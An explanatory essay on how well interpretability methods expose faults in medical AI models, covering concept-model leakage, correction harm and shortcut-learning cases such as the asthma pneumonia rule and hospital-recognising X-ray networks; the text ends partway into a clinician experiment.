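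Some kinds of explanation already guarantee something about the model. If software finds the possible patient *most similar* to the original who would get a different result, anyone more similar than that must get the same result as the original. This is informative for any model. In practice, software usually finds a similar patient who would get a different result, but can't guarantee that it is the most similar one.

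The group concludes that it is hard to imagine current methods being suitable for auditing or high-risk uses under the EU's AI Act without such guarantees. It is fair to ask vendors for them. But the theorem concerns what a user can deduce when almost any function is possible, and real networks may be more constrained. The paper cites accurate image classifiers with low curvature, though it doesn't establish how smooth a model has to be before its explanations are useful in practice.

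The definition is also stricter than some doctors need. In an additive model, SHAP recovers exactly how much each variable contributed to a patient's prediction. But if the model's curves can be arbitrarily jagged, the explanation counts as uninformative, because it doesn't limit what the model predicts for anyone else. A doctor with one patient might be satisfied with the exact contributions, though an auditor would not be. Günther's group replies that nobody can judge an explanation method from isolated explanations. They are right about judging the method, but less obviously right about what the doctor needs.

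### Many patients and named variables

Post-hoc methods are easier to justify for finding gross faults across many patients. Günther's group expects that many explanations together could reveal a model's reliance on a misleading feature even where a single one could not. But they add that uninformative explanations stay uninformative however many there are. A developer who looks through a thousand maps is therefore relying on the network being reasonably smooth.

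Health records make the search easier. In *Before the Clinic*, Bakumenko, Masino and Hoelscher (2025) describe a check in which developers rank variables by how much they influence a model across all its patients. If a sepsis model depends heavily on a variable unrelated to how sepsis works, such as ward number, that variable will rank high, and a clinician can recognise it as an odd reason to predict sepsis. Cinà's group pointed out that named variables have this advantage over pixels.

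But clear feature names don't make the scores faithful. The 2025 theorems apply to tables as much as to images, and LIME has already done badly on a readable model. A misleading score for "glucose" may even be more persuasive than a vague blotch on an image. Bakumenko and colleagues therefore want developers to run the scrambling and deletion tests on their explanations, and to check that nearly identical patients get similar ones, before clinicians see any of them. They regard these checks as preparation for user studies.

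None of these tests measured what happened to patients. A radiologist may overrule a correct output because of a faithful map, or take a useful second look because of a rough one, so the effect on clinicians has to be tested separately. After finding a fault, developers also have to fix it and test the result. If they remove the ward number and retrain the sepsis model, they can check its accuracy on new patients without any explanation, but they need a trial to find out whether fewer people die of sepsis.

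## Whether concept models use their concepts as labelled

A concept model needs no second model to explain it, because its last stage computes the diagnosis from the same scores that the doctor reads. This avoids the mismatch between explanation and model that Rudin objects to in post-hoc explanations. But a score labelled "asymmetry" can also contain other information, and then the doctor misunderstands what the diagnosis is based on, even though she can see the scores.

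### How developers train a concept model

Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the model's two parts, *g* (which predicts concept scores from the image) and *f* (which predicts the diagnosis from those scores), on images that people had labelled with both the findings and the diagnosis.

- In independent training, developers train *g* to predict the findings and train *f* to predict the diagnosis from the *true* findings. The two parts meet only in the finished model.
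- In sequential training, they train *g* first and then train *f* on the scores that *g* produces, mistakes included.
- In joint training, they train both parts at once.

Joint training minimises

Σᵢ [ *L*_Y( *f*(*g*(*xᵢ*)), *yᵢ* ) + λ Σⱼ *L*_C( *gⱼ*(*xᵢ*), *cᵢⱼ* ) ],

where *i* runs over the images and *j* over the concepts. *L*_Y measures the error in the diagnosis, *L*_C measures the error in a finding, and λ sets how much the findings count. With λ close to zero, the result is an ordinary black box. With a very large λ, it approaches sequential training.

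Concept models are meant to give doctors a list of findings that they can read and correct. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections on knee X-rays by replacing the model's scores with the values that radiologists had recorded. On an arthritis scale of 0 to 3, correcting two of the ten findings cut the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. But one model, trained to predict the findings and the grade together, gave the findings very little weight in training (λ = 0.01), and replacing its scores with the radiologists' values made its grades slightly less accurate.

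### A concept that is always right and means nothing

An invented example shows how a correct finding can make a diagnosis worse. Suppose a model judges photographs of skin lesions by a single concept, asymmetry. Every lesion in the collection is asymmetric, so the true value is always 1. Doctors laid a ruler beside the malignant lesions, and the ruler raises the asymmetry score slightly. Malignant lesions score 0.9 and benign ones 0.8, and the final layer classifies anything above 0.85 as malignant.

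| Lesion | True value | Model's score | Diagnosis | Diagnosis after correcting the score to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant, with ruler | 1 | 0.9 | malignant | malignant |
| Benign, no ruler | 1 | 0.8 | benign | malignant (wrong) |
| Malignant, from a clinic that doesn't use rulers | 1 | 0.8 | benign (wrong) | malignant |

Testers usually count a score above 0.5 as "present", so the model's concept accuracy is 100%. Its diagnoses on the original collection are also all correct. But every patient's lesion is asymmetric, so asymmetry can't distinguish benign lesions from malignant ones, and the model's diagnoses depend on the ruler instead. If a doctor correctly marks a benign lesion as definitely asymmetric, the model changes its diagnosis to malignant. In a collection with equal numbers of benign and malignant lesions, correcting every score would reduce diagnostic accuracy from 100%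 to 50%.

Joint training encourages this behaviour. Suppose *L*_C is cross-entropy, which for a finding that is present equals −ln(score). If every lesion scored 0.9, the average concept loss would be 0.105. Lowering the benign lesions to 0.8 raises it to 0.164, but the diagnosis loss can then fall from 0.693, the value for guessing at even odds, to almost zero. With λ = 1 the total loss falls by about 0.63, and it would still fall for any λ below about 12.

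### How researchers found leakage

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) tested the knee model by giving it only one concept at a time. One finding should predict the arthritis grade much less well than ten. A predictor given the radiologists' true value for a single finding had an error between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the finding. The jointly trained models had errors between 0.44 and 0.50 with one concept, nearly as low as the 0.42 they reached with all ten. A single score labelled with one finding therefore contained most of the network's information about the grade. Sequentially trained models had errors between 0.56 and 0.76, fairly close to those obtained with the true values.

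The same researchers also made saliency maps for individual concepts in the bird model. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the maps for "leg color" missed the leg. This is weaker evidence because, as Margeloiu and colleagues acknowledge, the maps themselves may be inaccurate.

Sequential training doesn't prevent leakage either. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a model to classify handwritten digits as odd or even using only the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed all the fours and fives from the data, so both concepts were false for every image and the accuracy should have been 50%. It was 69%, even though the concept part had finished training before the odd-or-even task was introduced. The concept scores still varied between images, because each score depends on how far the image lies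 from the concept's boundary. A 9 may look more like a 4 than a 0 does, and the final part can learn from such differences.

Leakage gets worse when the concept list is incomplete. In another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, the right answer depended on three independent facts, but the concept list contained only two. A network given the true values of those two facts had an AUC of 0.875. A jointly trained concept model with the same two concepts reached 0.999, because its concept scores also carried information about the third fact. The researchers warn that even if a model's score for "increased tremors" predicts Parkinson's disease well, tremors themselves may not be strongly related to the disease in the data.

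In 2022 Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured the effect on corrections. They used records from 17,289 hospital patients to predict an early-warning score, which rises when vital signs are abnormal, and repeated the work on the bird photographs. In the table, a "soft" model passes probabilities to its final part, and a "yes-or-no" model passes only whether each concept is present.

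| Model | Patients: all findings right | Patients: warning score right | Birds: all attributes right | Birds: species right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 32.1% | 47.9% | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 1 | 38.7% | 48.0% | 47.7% | 75.4% |
| Soft, independent | 38.7% | 45.9% | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Yes-or-no | 38.7% | 46.6% | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Yes-or-no, each finding predicted in light of earlier ones | 41.0% | 48.5% | 81.4% | 81.7% |

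The bird model in the top row got all 112 attributes right for only about one bird in a thousand, but it named the species correctly 82% of the time. Scoring each attribute separately is less strict. Koh and colleagues trained the same kind of model, with the same λ, and reported that it got about 97% of individual attributes right. Anyone who reads a concept accuracy in a vendor's brochure should check which measure it uses.

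When Havasi and colleagues corrected the findings, the jointly and sequentially trained soft models got worse, and they still made mistakes after receiving every true value. Koh and colleagues had already found that corrections did not help their jointly trained bird model. Its final part took raw scores rather than probabilities, so to correct a finding they had to insert a typical high or low score from the training data. Corrections worked better in a version that took probabilities, which they could edit directly, but before any correction that version misidentified 22.4% of the birds, compared with 19.9% for the version that took raw scores. The hospital test is also limited because nobody had annotated findings in those records, so the researchers derived them from the vital signs by rule.

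### Putting a number on leakage

More recent work tries to measure leakage directly. A common measure, concept-task leakage, compares how much the score and the true finding each reveal about the diagnosis:

leakage of concept *j* = *I*(*Ĉⱼ*; *Y*) − *I*(*Cⱼ*; *Y*).

*I* is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. *Ĉⱼ* is the model's score and *Cⱼ* is the true value. In the ruler example, true asymmetry gives no information about malignancy (0 bits), while the score determines it completely (1 bit if half the lesions are malignant), so the leakage is 1 bit. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) uses a slightly different definition, the information that the scores add once the true findings are known, which also gives 1 bit here. A second measure, interconcept leakage, makes the same comparison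 for pairs of concepts. It is high when, for example, the score for "streaks" gives more information about the score for "asymmetry" than the true findings would.

A low leakage score can be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* reports concept-task leakage, from one training run each, of 0.052 for an ordinary concept model and 0.098 for a concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a list of numbers instead of a single score. A third design, ECBM, scored only 0.002 because it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts, so the concepts have nothing to leak. A buyer who chose the model with the lowest leakage would therefore get the one whose diagnosis depends least on its concepts.

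Leakage is also hard to measure outside artificial data, because researchers have to train another model to estimate the leaked information. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, found that the stability of their measure depended on which classifier they used. They tested it mainly on synthetic data and left real data to future work. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) uses a more practical measure, which compares a simple classifier trained on the true concepts with one trained on the predicted concepts and treats any advantage of the second as leakage. It also describes a model that encoded the name of a basketball team in the concept "young" and used it to predict that the person in a picture was male.

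*Improving ARDS Diagnosis Through Context-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) tests concept models on acute respiratory distress syndrome, a form of sudden lung failure. Its model uses additional concepts, such as pneumonia and aspiration, and had less interconcept leakage than a plain concept model. This fits the experiment with the missing third fact, in which an incomplete list made leakage worse. According to the paper, a negative figure for concept-task leakage is not a good result, because it means that the model has learned the concept badly.

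### When a correct correction makes things worse

Correcting a concept can make the prediction worse even when there is no leakage. Suppose a readable final layer gives two points for asymmetry and two for an irregular border, and calls a lesion malignant at three points or more. One benign lesion is asymmetric with a smooth border, so it should get two points. The model misses the asymmetry and wrongly reports an irregular border, so it also gives two points. If a doctor corrects only the asymmetry, the total rises to four and the model calls the benign lesion malignant. If she corrects both findings, the total returns to two.

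Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argue that partial corrections deserve most of the attention, because a model may have hundreds of concepts and nobody will check them all. They define the harm of correcting a set of findings *S* as

η(*S*) = average loss after correcting *S* − average loss before any correction,

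so a positive number means that correct information made the predictions worse on average. In their experiments, harm tended to be greater when the concept list was less complete. Training the model to do well once *all* findings are corrected reduced the harm at that end point but did not reliably prevent it along the way.

Verghese and colleagues also respond to *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026), which argues that leaked information need not be a fault. By their account, it holds that leakage does no harm if the model has a separate channel for everything relevant that the findings miss, and if the information about each finding stays in that finding's own score. Verghese and colleagues prove that these conditions are not enough. They construct cases in which the model comes very close to meeting both conditions and gets a finding wrong only, say, 1% of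 the time, yet correcting the finding raises the average loss by an arbitrarily large amount. The proof does not show that such cases are common in hospitals.

They propose a training penalty that applies whenever correcting one more finding raises the loss. It greatly reduced harm in their tests while preserving accuracy. But Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Harm Misleads*, point out that a model can reduce harm simply by responding less to the doctor. They separate the two effects:

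loss after correction = loss before correction + harm − useful gain.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that corrections to a model cause 5 units of harm and 30 of gain, for a net benefit of 25. If the model responded half as strongly to every correction, the harm would fall to roughly 2.5 and the gain to roughly 15. The model would look safer, but its net benefit would also halve, to about 12.5.

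Lai and colleagues compared two ways of training concept models to classify breast lesions on ultrasound as benign or malignant. The models used six groups of findings from BI-RADS, the standard vocabulary for describing breast lesions. One method minimised the average loss over the possible corrections of each image, and the other minimised the loss under the worst correction. Both kinds of model had the same starting predictions, so only their responses to corrections differed. The researchers tested seven combinations of training data on three image collections. In all 21 comparisons, worst-case training reduced the harm from corrections but lost more useful gain than it saved in harm. When both models had trained on a private collection and were tested on new images from it, the worst-case model's loss after correction was higher by 0.009. When they had trained on the two public collections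 and were tested on the private one, it was higher by 0.179, which is large given that guessing at even odds gives a loss of 0.693.

They also tried the penalty that Verghese and colleagues proposed, on 80 sets of bird attributes. It reduced harm in all 80 sets but also raised the loss in all 80, and almost all of that increase was present before anyone made a correction. When a model's predictions start out worse, a correction has less room to do harm. The loss can rise while accuracy is preserved, because accuracy counts only right answers, while the loss also increases with misplaced confidence. A doctor who reads the predicted percentage would notice the difference.

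### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedy is to pass only yes or no to the final part. In the ruler example, 0.9 and 0.8 both become "asymmetric", and the model can no longer tell the lesions apart. Its accuracy falls to that of guessing, because asymmetry does not help it classify the lesions in that collection. In tests by Havasi and colleagues, accuracy fell much less, to about one percentage point below the best soft models on the hospital data and three points below on the birds. They recovered most of this loss by letting the model use its earlier findings to predict each new one, so that it could learn, for instance, that an animal with scales has no fur. This raised the training time on the hospital data from about nine minutes to about an hour, which hardly matters to a hospital.

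Yes-or-no concepts can leak information too. Although each answer holds at most one bit, a hundred answers together can hold up to a hundred. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts captured a surprising amount of information about the images. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) likewise warns that irrelevant concepts can carry unintended information.

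Independent training does not reward leakage, since the final part learns only from true findings. Margeloiu and colleagues thought it might be the only version with all the intended benefits of concept models. The drawback is that the final part has never seen the imperfect scores it will receive in use. On the knee X-rays this made little difference (a typical error of 0.435, against 0.418 for joint training), but on the birds the error rate was 24.0%, against 19.9% for joint training. Once every finding had been corrected, the independent model was more accurate than the joint one on the knees. So the choice depends partly on how often doctors will make corrections.

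A third remedy accepts that the list is incomplete and adds a side channel, a separate route by which the rest of the image can affect the diagnosis. Koh and colleagues worried that a doctor could then no longer correct one finding cleanly, because the side channel might contain the same finding. In the experiments by Havasi and colleagues, corrections stayed about as effective as before. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* nevertheless cites their paper for the view that side channels sacrifice both readability and the ability to correct. The loss of readability is real, since part of the diagnosis now has no named reason. Havasi and colleagues suggest reporting how large that part is with a completeness score,

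*C* = *I*(*y*; *c*) / *I*(*y*; *c*, *x*),

which is the share of the available information about the diagnosis that the named findings supply. A score of 1 means that the findings are enough. A doctor could reasonably treat a model at 0.95 very differently from one at 0.4.

Developers can also try to remove the extra information during training. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) points out that ordinary training requires a score to predict its concept but allows it to contain other information. The paper uses the information bottleneck, a method that rewards keeping what is relevant and discarding the rest. It also notes that concept embedding models, which developers adopted to recover accuracy, may be even less interpretable than standard concept bottleneck models. The accuracy a model can reach still depends on its list of concepts, and improving the list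 takes experts' time.

### When "this looks like that" means something else

Prototype networks use comparisons instead of named findings. They show the radiologist a patch of her patient's scan beside a patch from a known case that the network rates as similar. To rate similarity, the network turns each patch into a list of numbers and measures how far apart the two lists are. The radiologist sees the pictures but not the numbers.

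In an invented example, the list has two entries, one for how spiky a mass's edge is and one for the graininess of the scanner. The prototype, a typical malignant edge, is (0.9, 0.8). A spiky mass from a different scanner is (0.9, 0.2), which is 0.6 away. A smoother mass from the prototype's scanner is (0.6, 0.8), which is 0.3 away. The network therefore rates the smoother mass as more like the prototype, but a radiologist who sees the pair will probably look for a resemblance in the edges. Real lists are much longer, and their entries have no names.

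Such mismatches occur. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, showed that deliberately crafted changes to an image, and even JPEG compression that people barely notice, can make a prototype network misjudge similarity. The mammography network that Grote favours has some protection, because radiologists marked the edges of masses in some of its training images. These marks show the network where to look but don't determine what it measures there. A developer can test what it measures by changing a scan's graininess, leaving the edge alone, and checking whether the similarity score changes.

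### What a tester can check

A readable step in the middle of a network evidently does not necessarily mean what it appears to mean. *Certified, Not Explained* (2026) makes the same distinction about its own model, which computes a nodule's malignancy score only from six concept probabilities. The paper gives a mathematical guarantee about what the model can depend on, but says this does not show whether the result would make sense to a person (its plausibility).

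But concept models are easier to check than heat maps, because somebody can write down the right answers. A radiologist can say whether an X-ray shows a bone spur. Nobody can say in the same way what a black box computed from the image, so researchers have to test heat maps indirectly, by hiding patches or scrambling weights. With a concept model, testers can compare the concept scores with the true findings, check whether the scores predict the diagnosis suspiciously well, and correct some findings to see how the diagnosis changes. Margeloiu and colleagues exposed the leakage with such tests less than a year after Koh and colleagues published the model. A hospital should ask for both a leakage figure and a correction test, since a model can do well on leakage by ignoring its concepts, as ECBM does.

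A concept layer may also give some protection against shortcuts. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own kind of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network misidentified 63% of the birds and the concept models 48% to 50%. Many species share an attribute such as a black wing, so the model sees it against many backgrounds and is less likely to associate it with one. They caution that the benefit depends on the concepts and on what changes between training and testing. A concept layer would not protect against the ruler, because that shortcut affects the concept score itself.

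All these checks need images with expert labels for every finding, which are expensive. For one of their ultrasound collections, Lai and colleagues had two specialists label the images independently and a third, with 16 years of experience, settle each disagreement. In the correction tests, software then entered the final labels as the truth. A doctor working alone will sometimes enter a wrong correction, and the model will recompute the diagnosis from it in the same way.

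## Faults found in medical models, and how they were found

Researchers who plant a shortcut, such as the hospital tag on the hand X-rays, know what their tests should find. Faults that developers introduce by accident, like those in the following cases, are harder to find because nobody knows what to look for. The methods that exposed these faults varied considerably.

### A readable rule about asthma

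*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large project in the mid-1990s in which several institutions tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die. The aim was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat the others at home. Neural networks predicted best, with an AUC of 0.86 on one set of patients, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. A less accurate program produced if-then rules, one of which predicted a lower risk of death for patients with a history of asthma than for other pneumonia patients.

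Doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but in the hospital records, pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than pneumonia patients in general. Hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked very well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of asthma patients die after going straight to intensive care and 25% would die at home. A model trained on the records will predict a 5% risk for them. If a hospital uses that prediction to decide whom to send home, it will send asthma patients home, and five times as many of them will die.

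The team judged the neural networks too risky for real patients and used logistic regression instead. They inferred from the rule program that the network rated asthma patients as low-risk, though many retellings, including London's, state this as fact. The inference was reasonable, since logistic regression had learned the same pattern. The team knew how to fix this problem, for example by retraining the network without asthma patients, but they rejected the network because they couldn't tell what else needed fixing. If pregnant women also got more aggressive treatment, for instance, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk, and nobody would have noticed.

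For their 2015 paper, Caruana and colleagues returned to 14,199 patients from the project with a readable additive model that also allows for pairs of variables:

log-odds of death = baseline + Σ *fⱼ*(*xⱼ*) + Σ *fᵢⱼ*(*xᵢ*, *xⱼ*).

Each of the 56 functions *f* is a graph that a doctor can look at. The model learned the asthma pattern again, but now a doctor could change it. Suppose, again with invented values, that everything else about a patient adds up to −2.2, a risk of about 10%. If the asthma graph contributes −0.3, the risk falls to 7.6%. If a doctor changes that to +0.3, it rises to 13%. The readable model's AUC was 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests. The comparison didn't include a neural network, which in the 1990s had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same patients.

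The new value for asthma has to come from medical judgement. If nearly all the asthma patients got intensive care, the records can't show how many would have died without it. The edited model will probably look slightly less accurate on held-out patients, because those patients got the same care.

Reading the other graphs turned up more problems. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause. The heart-rate graph was flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute, and when they checked, they found no patient with a recorded rate in that range. The database apparently stored every normal heart rate as 0.

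### Was the asthma prediction wrong?

London replies that the prediction was correct. Under existing care, pneumonia patients with asthma do die less often, and a hospital could use that fact to look for other groups who might benefit from more treatment. The prediction is misleading only if it is used to decide who needs treatment, because it already includes the effect of treatment. Predictions for every other patient in the records have the same limitation, since all of them got some kind of care. London therefore sees the case as support for limiting each model to the decisions it has been tested on.

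He is right about what the number means. But the project planned to use it for the decision where it misleads, so the fault was real, and his remedy would have been a risky way to find it. Testing the model on held-out patients wouldn't reveal the problem, nor would testing it on patients from another hospital that also sends people with asthma to intensive care. A trial in which the model decided admissions could reveal it, but some asthma patients might die at home first. Reading one rule revealed it with almost no effort.

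Caruana (2017) draws a much stronger conclusion in a set of lecture slides, arguing that a model with an AUC of 0.95 on test data isn't safe to use on patients until a human expert can understand and edit it. The asthma case doesn't quite support that, because the problem that the rule program exposed was in the records and affected every model trained on them, readable or not. A hospital could train a readable model just to look for such patterns and then deploy a black box trained on corrected data. The 1990s team's worry would still apply, though, because a more accurate network may have learned patterns that the readable model missed.

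### An X-ray network that recognised the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They set aside 3,807 X-rays from Indiana for external validation. A network trained on both sources had an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from those two sources and 0.815 on the Indiana X-rays. With the cut-off set to catch at least 95% of pneumonias, it wrongly flagged 29% of the X-rays without pneumonia from those two sources and 77% of those from Indiana.

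The mix of patients explained this. About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays carried a pneumonia label, against 1.2% of those from the NIH, so a network could do well by recognising the hospital. After outside review of their analysis, the researchers tested a rule that ignored the lungs and ranked X-rays only by hospital, and it had an AUC of 0.861. The network's real skill at reading lungs was closer to its AUCs within each hospital, 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH.

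They then varied the mixture. In each version they drew 10,000 patients from each hospital and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5%.

| Pneumonia rate in training data | AUC on new patients from the same hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% at both hospitals | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% Mount Sinai, 1% NIH | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% Mount Sinai, 0.1% NIH | 0.899 | 0.641 |

As the hospital became a better clue to pneumonia, the internal result improved and the external one got worse. A buyer who saw only the middle column would choose the worst model. Indiana had 39 pneumonia cases, so its figures are imprecise, but the gap in the bottom row is too large to be due to chance.

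A separate network trained to name the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from the NIH and Mount Sinai. Heat maps showed that it used a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. But the token wasn't necessary, since on average 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH X-ray were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty. Within Mount Sinai, a network could also separate ward patients from emergency patients without error. The researchers discovered why only when they looked through the images. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with the colours inverted.

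The study used old X-rays, so it exposed no patients.

### Would an interpretable model have caught it?

Rudin says that Zech's network had picked up on the word "portable". She writes that with an interpretable model, "or even an explainable model", the problem "would never have gone unnoticed".

She is partly right, but the researchers did notice the problem, and a post-hoc explanation helped them do so. *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?*, an essay by one of the researchers, shows heat maps with high values on the "PORTABLE" label. Technicians use portable machines for patients too sick to leave their beds, so the label predicts disease. On one X-ray, the network ranked the patient in the top 3% for pneumonia risk, but its heat map had negative values on the most suspicious parts of the lung and positive values at the edges of the image. This counts against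 the paper's main advice, which is to stop using such explanations.

The heat maps were less useful for finding the larger fault. External validation and the hospital-only ranking showed that the network's good result depended on where the X-rays came from. Nobody tried an interpretable image model on these X-rays, and it's far from clear that one would have helped. Information about the hospital was spread over most of the image, so a reader had no single mark to spot. Even a prototype network's similarity scores could have depended on the scanner.

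External validation can also miss faults. The essay notes that doctors everywhere order portable X-rays for very sick patients, so a network that relies on the label would probably keep working at a new hospital. It would still be nearly useless to a doctor, who already knows that her patient is too sick to get up. Chest drains cause a similar problem, because doctors insert them to treat a collapsed lung and a network can learn to detect the drain instead. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) found that performance fell on two large X-ray collections when the images with drains were left out. Zech and colleagues note that such a network might miss an untreated collapsed lung in an emergency patient because there is no drain to detect.

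### Covid-19 in the corner of the film

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected Covid-19 on chest X-rays very accurately. Many took the positive images from one source and the negative ones from another, so any difference between the sources also separated the positive images from the negative ones. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt such networks to examine them in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020). One training set combined the NIH X-rays with Covid-19 images from publications and websites. The other used two collections from a single region, which looked like a fairer comparison.

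Networks trained on either set had an AUC above 0.99 on new images from the same set, but their AUCs on the other set were 0.70 and 0.76. The researchers tested two other explanations for the gap by restricting the positive label to images where a radiologist had seen signs of Covid-19, and by trying simpler models, including a logistic regression. Neither change closed the gap. Even a simple formula can learn the same shortcuts as a deep network if its inputs are pixels.

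To find out what the networks relied on, DeGrave and colleagues combined three methods:

1. Saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they frequently highlighted the left-right markers. They also picked out arrows drawn on published images, the edges of the film and the diaphragm. Radiologists don't routinely look at the diaphragm for Covid-19.
2. A generative network learned to redraw negative X-rays so that they resembled positive ones, and the reverse. It changed the whiteness of the lungs, which is a real sign of the disease, but it also added and removed markers and altered the borders.
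3. The researchers then changed the images by hand. They swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, and compared the effect with swapping random patches of the same size.

In the paper's example, giving a positive X-ray the marker from a negative one lowered the network's log-odds of Covid-19 from 10.00 to 4.37, which cut the odds by a factor of about 280. The network still gave the patient a 99% chance of having the disease. So the marker affected the prediction far more than it should have, but the prediction didn't depend on it alone.

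The third step makes this evidence much better than a heat map alone, because the swap tested what the maps suggested. It also helped that the researchers had good reason to suspect the data from the start, since Adebayo's group found that saliency maps work best in that situation.

DeGrave and colleagues conclude that explainable AI should be a prerequisite for clinical use, because a shortcut can survive external validation. If men are more often positive than women at every hospital, for instance, a network that detects sex will seem accurate at all of them. Ghassemi's group would accept this use of explanations, since developers are auditing a model rather than judging one patient. But external validation had already shown that these networks weren't fit for use, and a hospital deciding whether to buy one needed no other evidence. The explanations were for finding out what to fix, which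 was mostly the data. Janizek told Physics World that new architectures had a limited effect, while better data had a "very sizable impact".

Later work tested the data itself for shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each detect one kind of shortcut, such as image sharpness. If a sharpness detector can separate a collection's positive images from its negative ones, a diagnostic network can do so too. The detectors found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a public collection made by computer scientists, but found neither in three collections curated by medical professionals.

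The networks that DeGrave and colleagues examined were replicas and were not used in patient care. According to *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, a review one year into the pandemic found a lack of clinically viable imaging models, and shortcut learning was a major reason.

### Dermatologists and redrawn skin lesions

In 2023 DeGrave, Lee and colleagues applied the redrawing method to five classifiers that distinguish melanoma from harmless lesions that resemble it. For each photograph, a generative model drew a near-copy that received a different prediction. Dermatologists then described the changes. Some involved features they use themselves, such as the pattern of pigment in the lesion. Others involved the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph.

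Colour balance depends largely on the camera and the lighting, so it's a poor reason to suspect cancer. Skin texture is harder to judge because sun damage changes it and also raises the risk of melanoma. A classifier that responds to texture may be using a real clue, or it may only have learned which clinic took the picture, and a redrawn image can't show which. The audit used stored photographs and didn't follow patients, so it can't show whether these features led to any harm.

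In 2026, Sadanandan and Behzadan used a much simpler test. They left out the X-rays that LLaVA-RAD was asked about and found that the model barely uses them. Anyone who can run a model can do this test, without access to its parameters or to new patients.

### Which check would have found which fault

Researchers ran external tests only on the two sets of X-ray networks, so the other entries in the external validation column are judgements about what such a test would probably have shown.

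| Fault | Visible by reading a model? | Visible by external validation? | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma lowers pneumonia risk | Yes | Probably not, because other hospitals also treat asthma patients aggressively | A readable rule |
| Normal heart rates stored as 0 | Yes | Yes, at a hospital that records normal rates | A readable graph |
| Pneumonia network recognises the hospital | Doubtful | Yes | External validation, then a hospital-only ranking |
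| Pneumonia network uses the "portable" label | Doubtful | Probably not | Heat maps |
| Covid-19 networks use markers and borders | Not from a formula over pixels | Yes | External validation, then maps and marker swaps |
| Skin classifiers use colour balance | No | Only if the new clinic's photographs differ in the right way | Redrawn images and dermatologists |
| LLaVA-RAD barely uses the image | No | Not if the new questions have the same usual answers | Removing the image |

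Reading the model exposed faults when its inputs were named columns in a table, and external validation exposed them when hospitals differed. Both methods could miss a model that relied on the "portable" label or on colour balance, or one that ignored the image. To find those faults, someone had to change the input or look at an explanation of the model's output.

The table can't show how common any of these faults is, because it lists famous cases, in which somebody found a striking fault. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* lists others, such as pen marks beside skin lesions, but they share the same bias. A marker in the corner of a scan is easier to illustrate in a paper than a network's slight over-reliance on graininess. Developers who find a fault before publication usually just fix it, and nobody can count undiscovered faults. To estimate a rate, researchers would have to run the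 same checks on a random sample of models in use. The comparison between readable models and black boxes has the same problem, since faults in a readable model are easier to see and report.

In all of these cases except LLaVA-RAD, someone needed medical knowledge to recognise the fault. A programmer might have taken the asthma rule for a discovery. Objecting to it required knowing that asthma is dangerous, and explaining it required knowing about intensive care admissions. The "portable" label means little to a person who doesn't know which patients get bedside X-rays. But medical knowledge wasn't always enough, even with a readable model. The 1990s team included doctors and caught the asthma rule, yet nobody questioned the similar patterns for chronic lung disease and chest pain until Caruana's group plotted them some twenty years later.

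## Experiments with clinicians who see explanations

Several groups have tested in experiments whether a heat map helps a doctor make better decisions about an individual patient and notice when the model is wrong.

### A heat map that showed the fault

The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers of health care AI to make their models' logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes an experiment that tested this idea. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, who published it in 2023, recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each read short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure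 or chronic lung disease was the cause.

The clinicians diagnosed two patients without help and six with a model's ratings. The model was reasonably accurate for three of those six, and the researchers had deliberately biased it for the other three. About half the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heat maps. Without help, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time.

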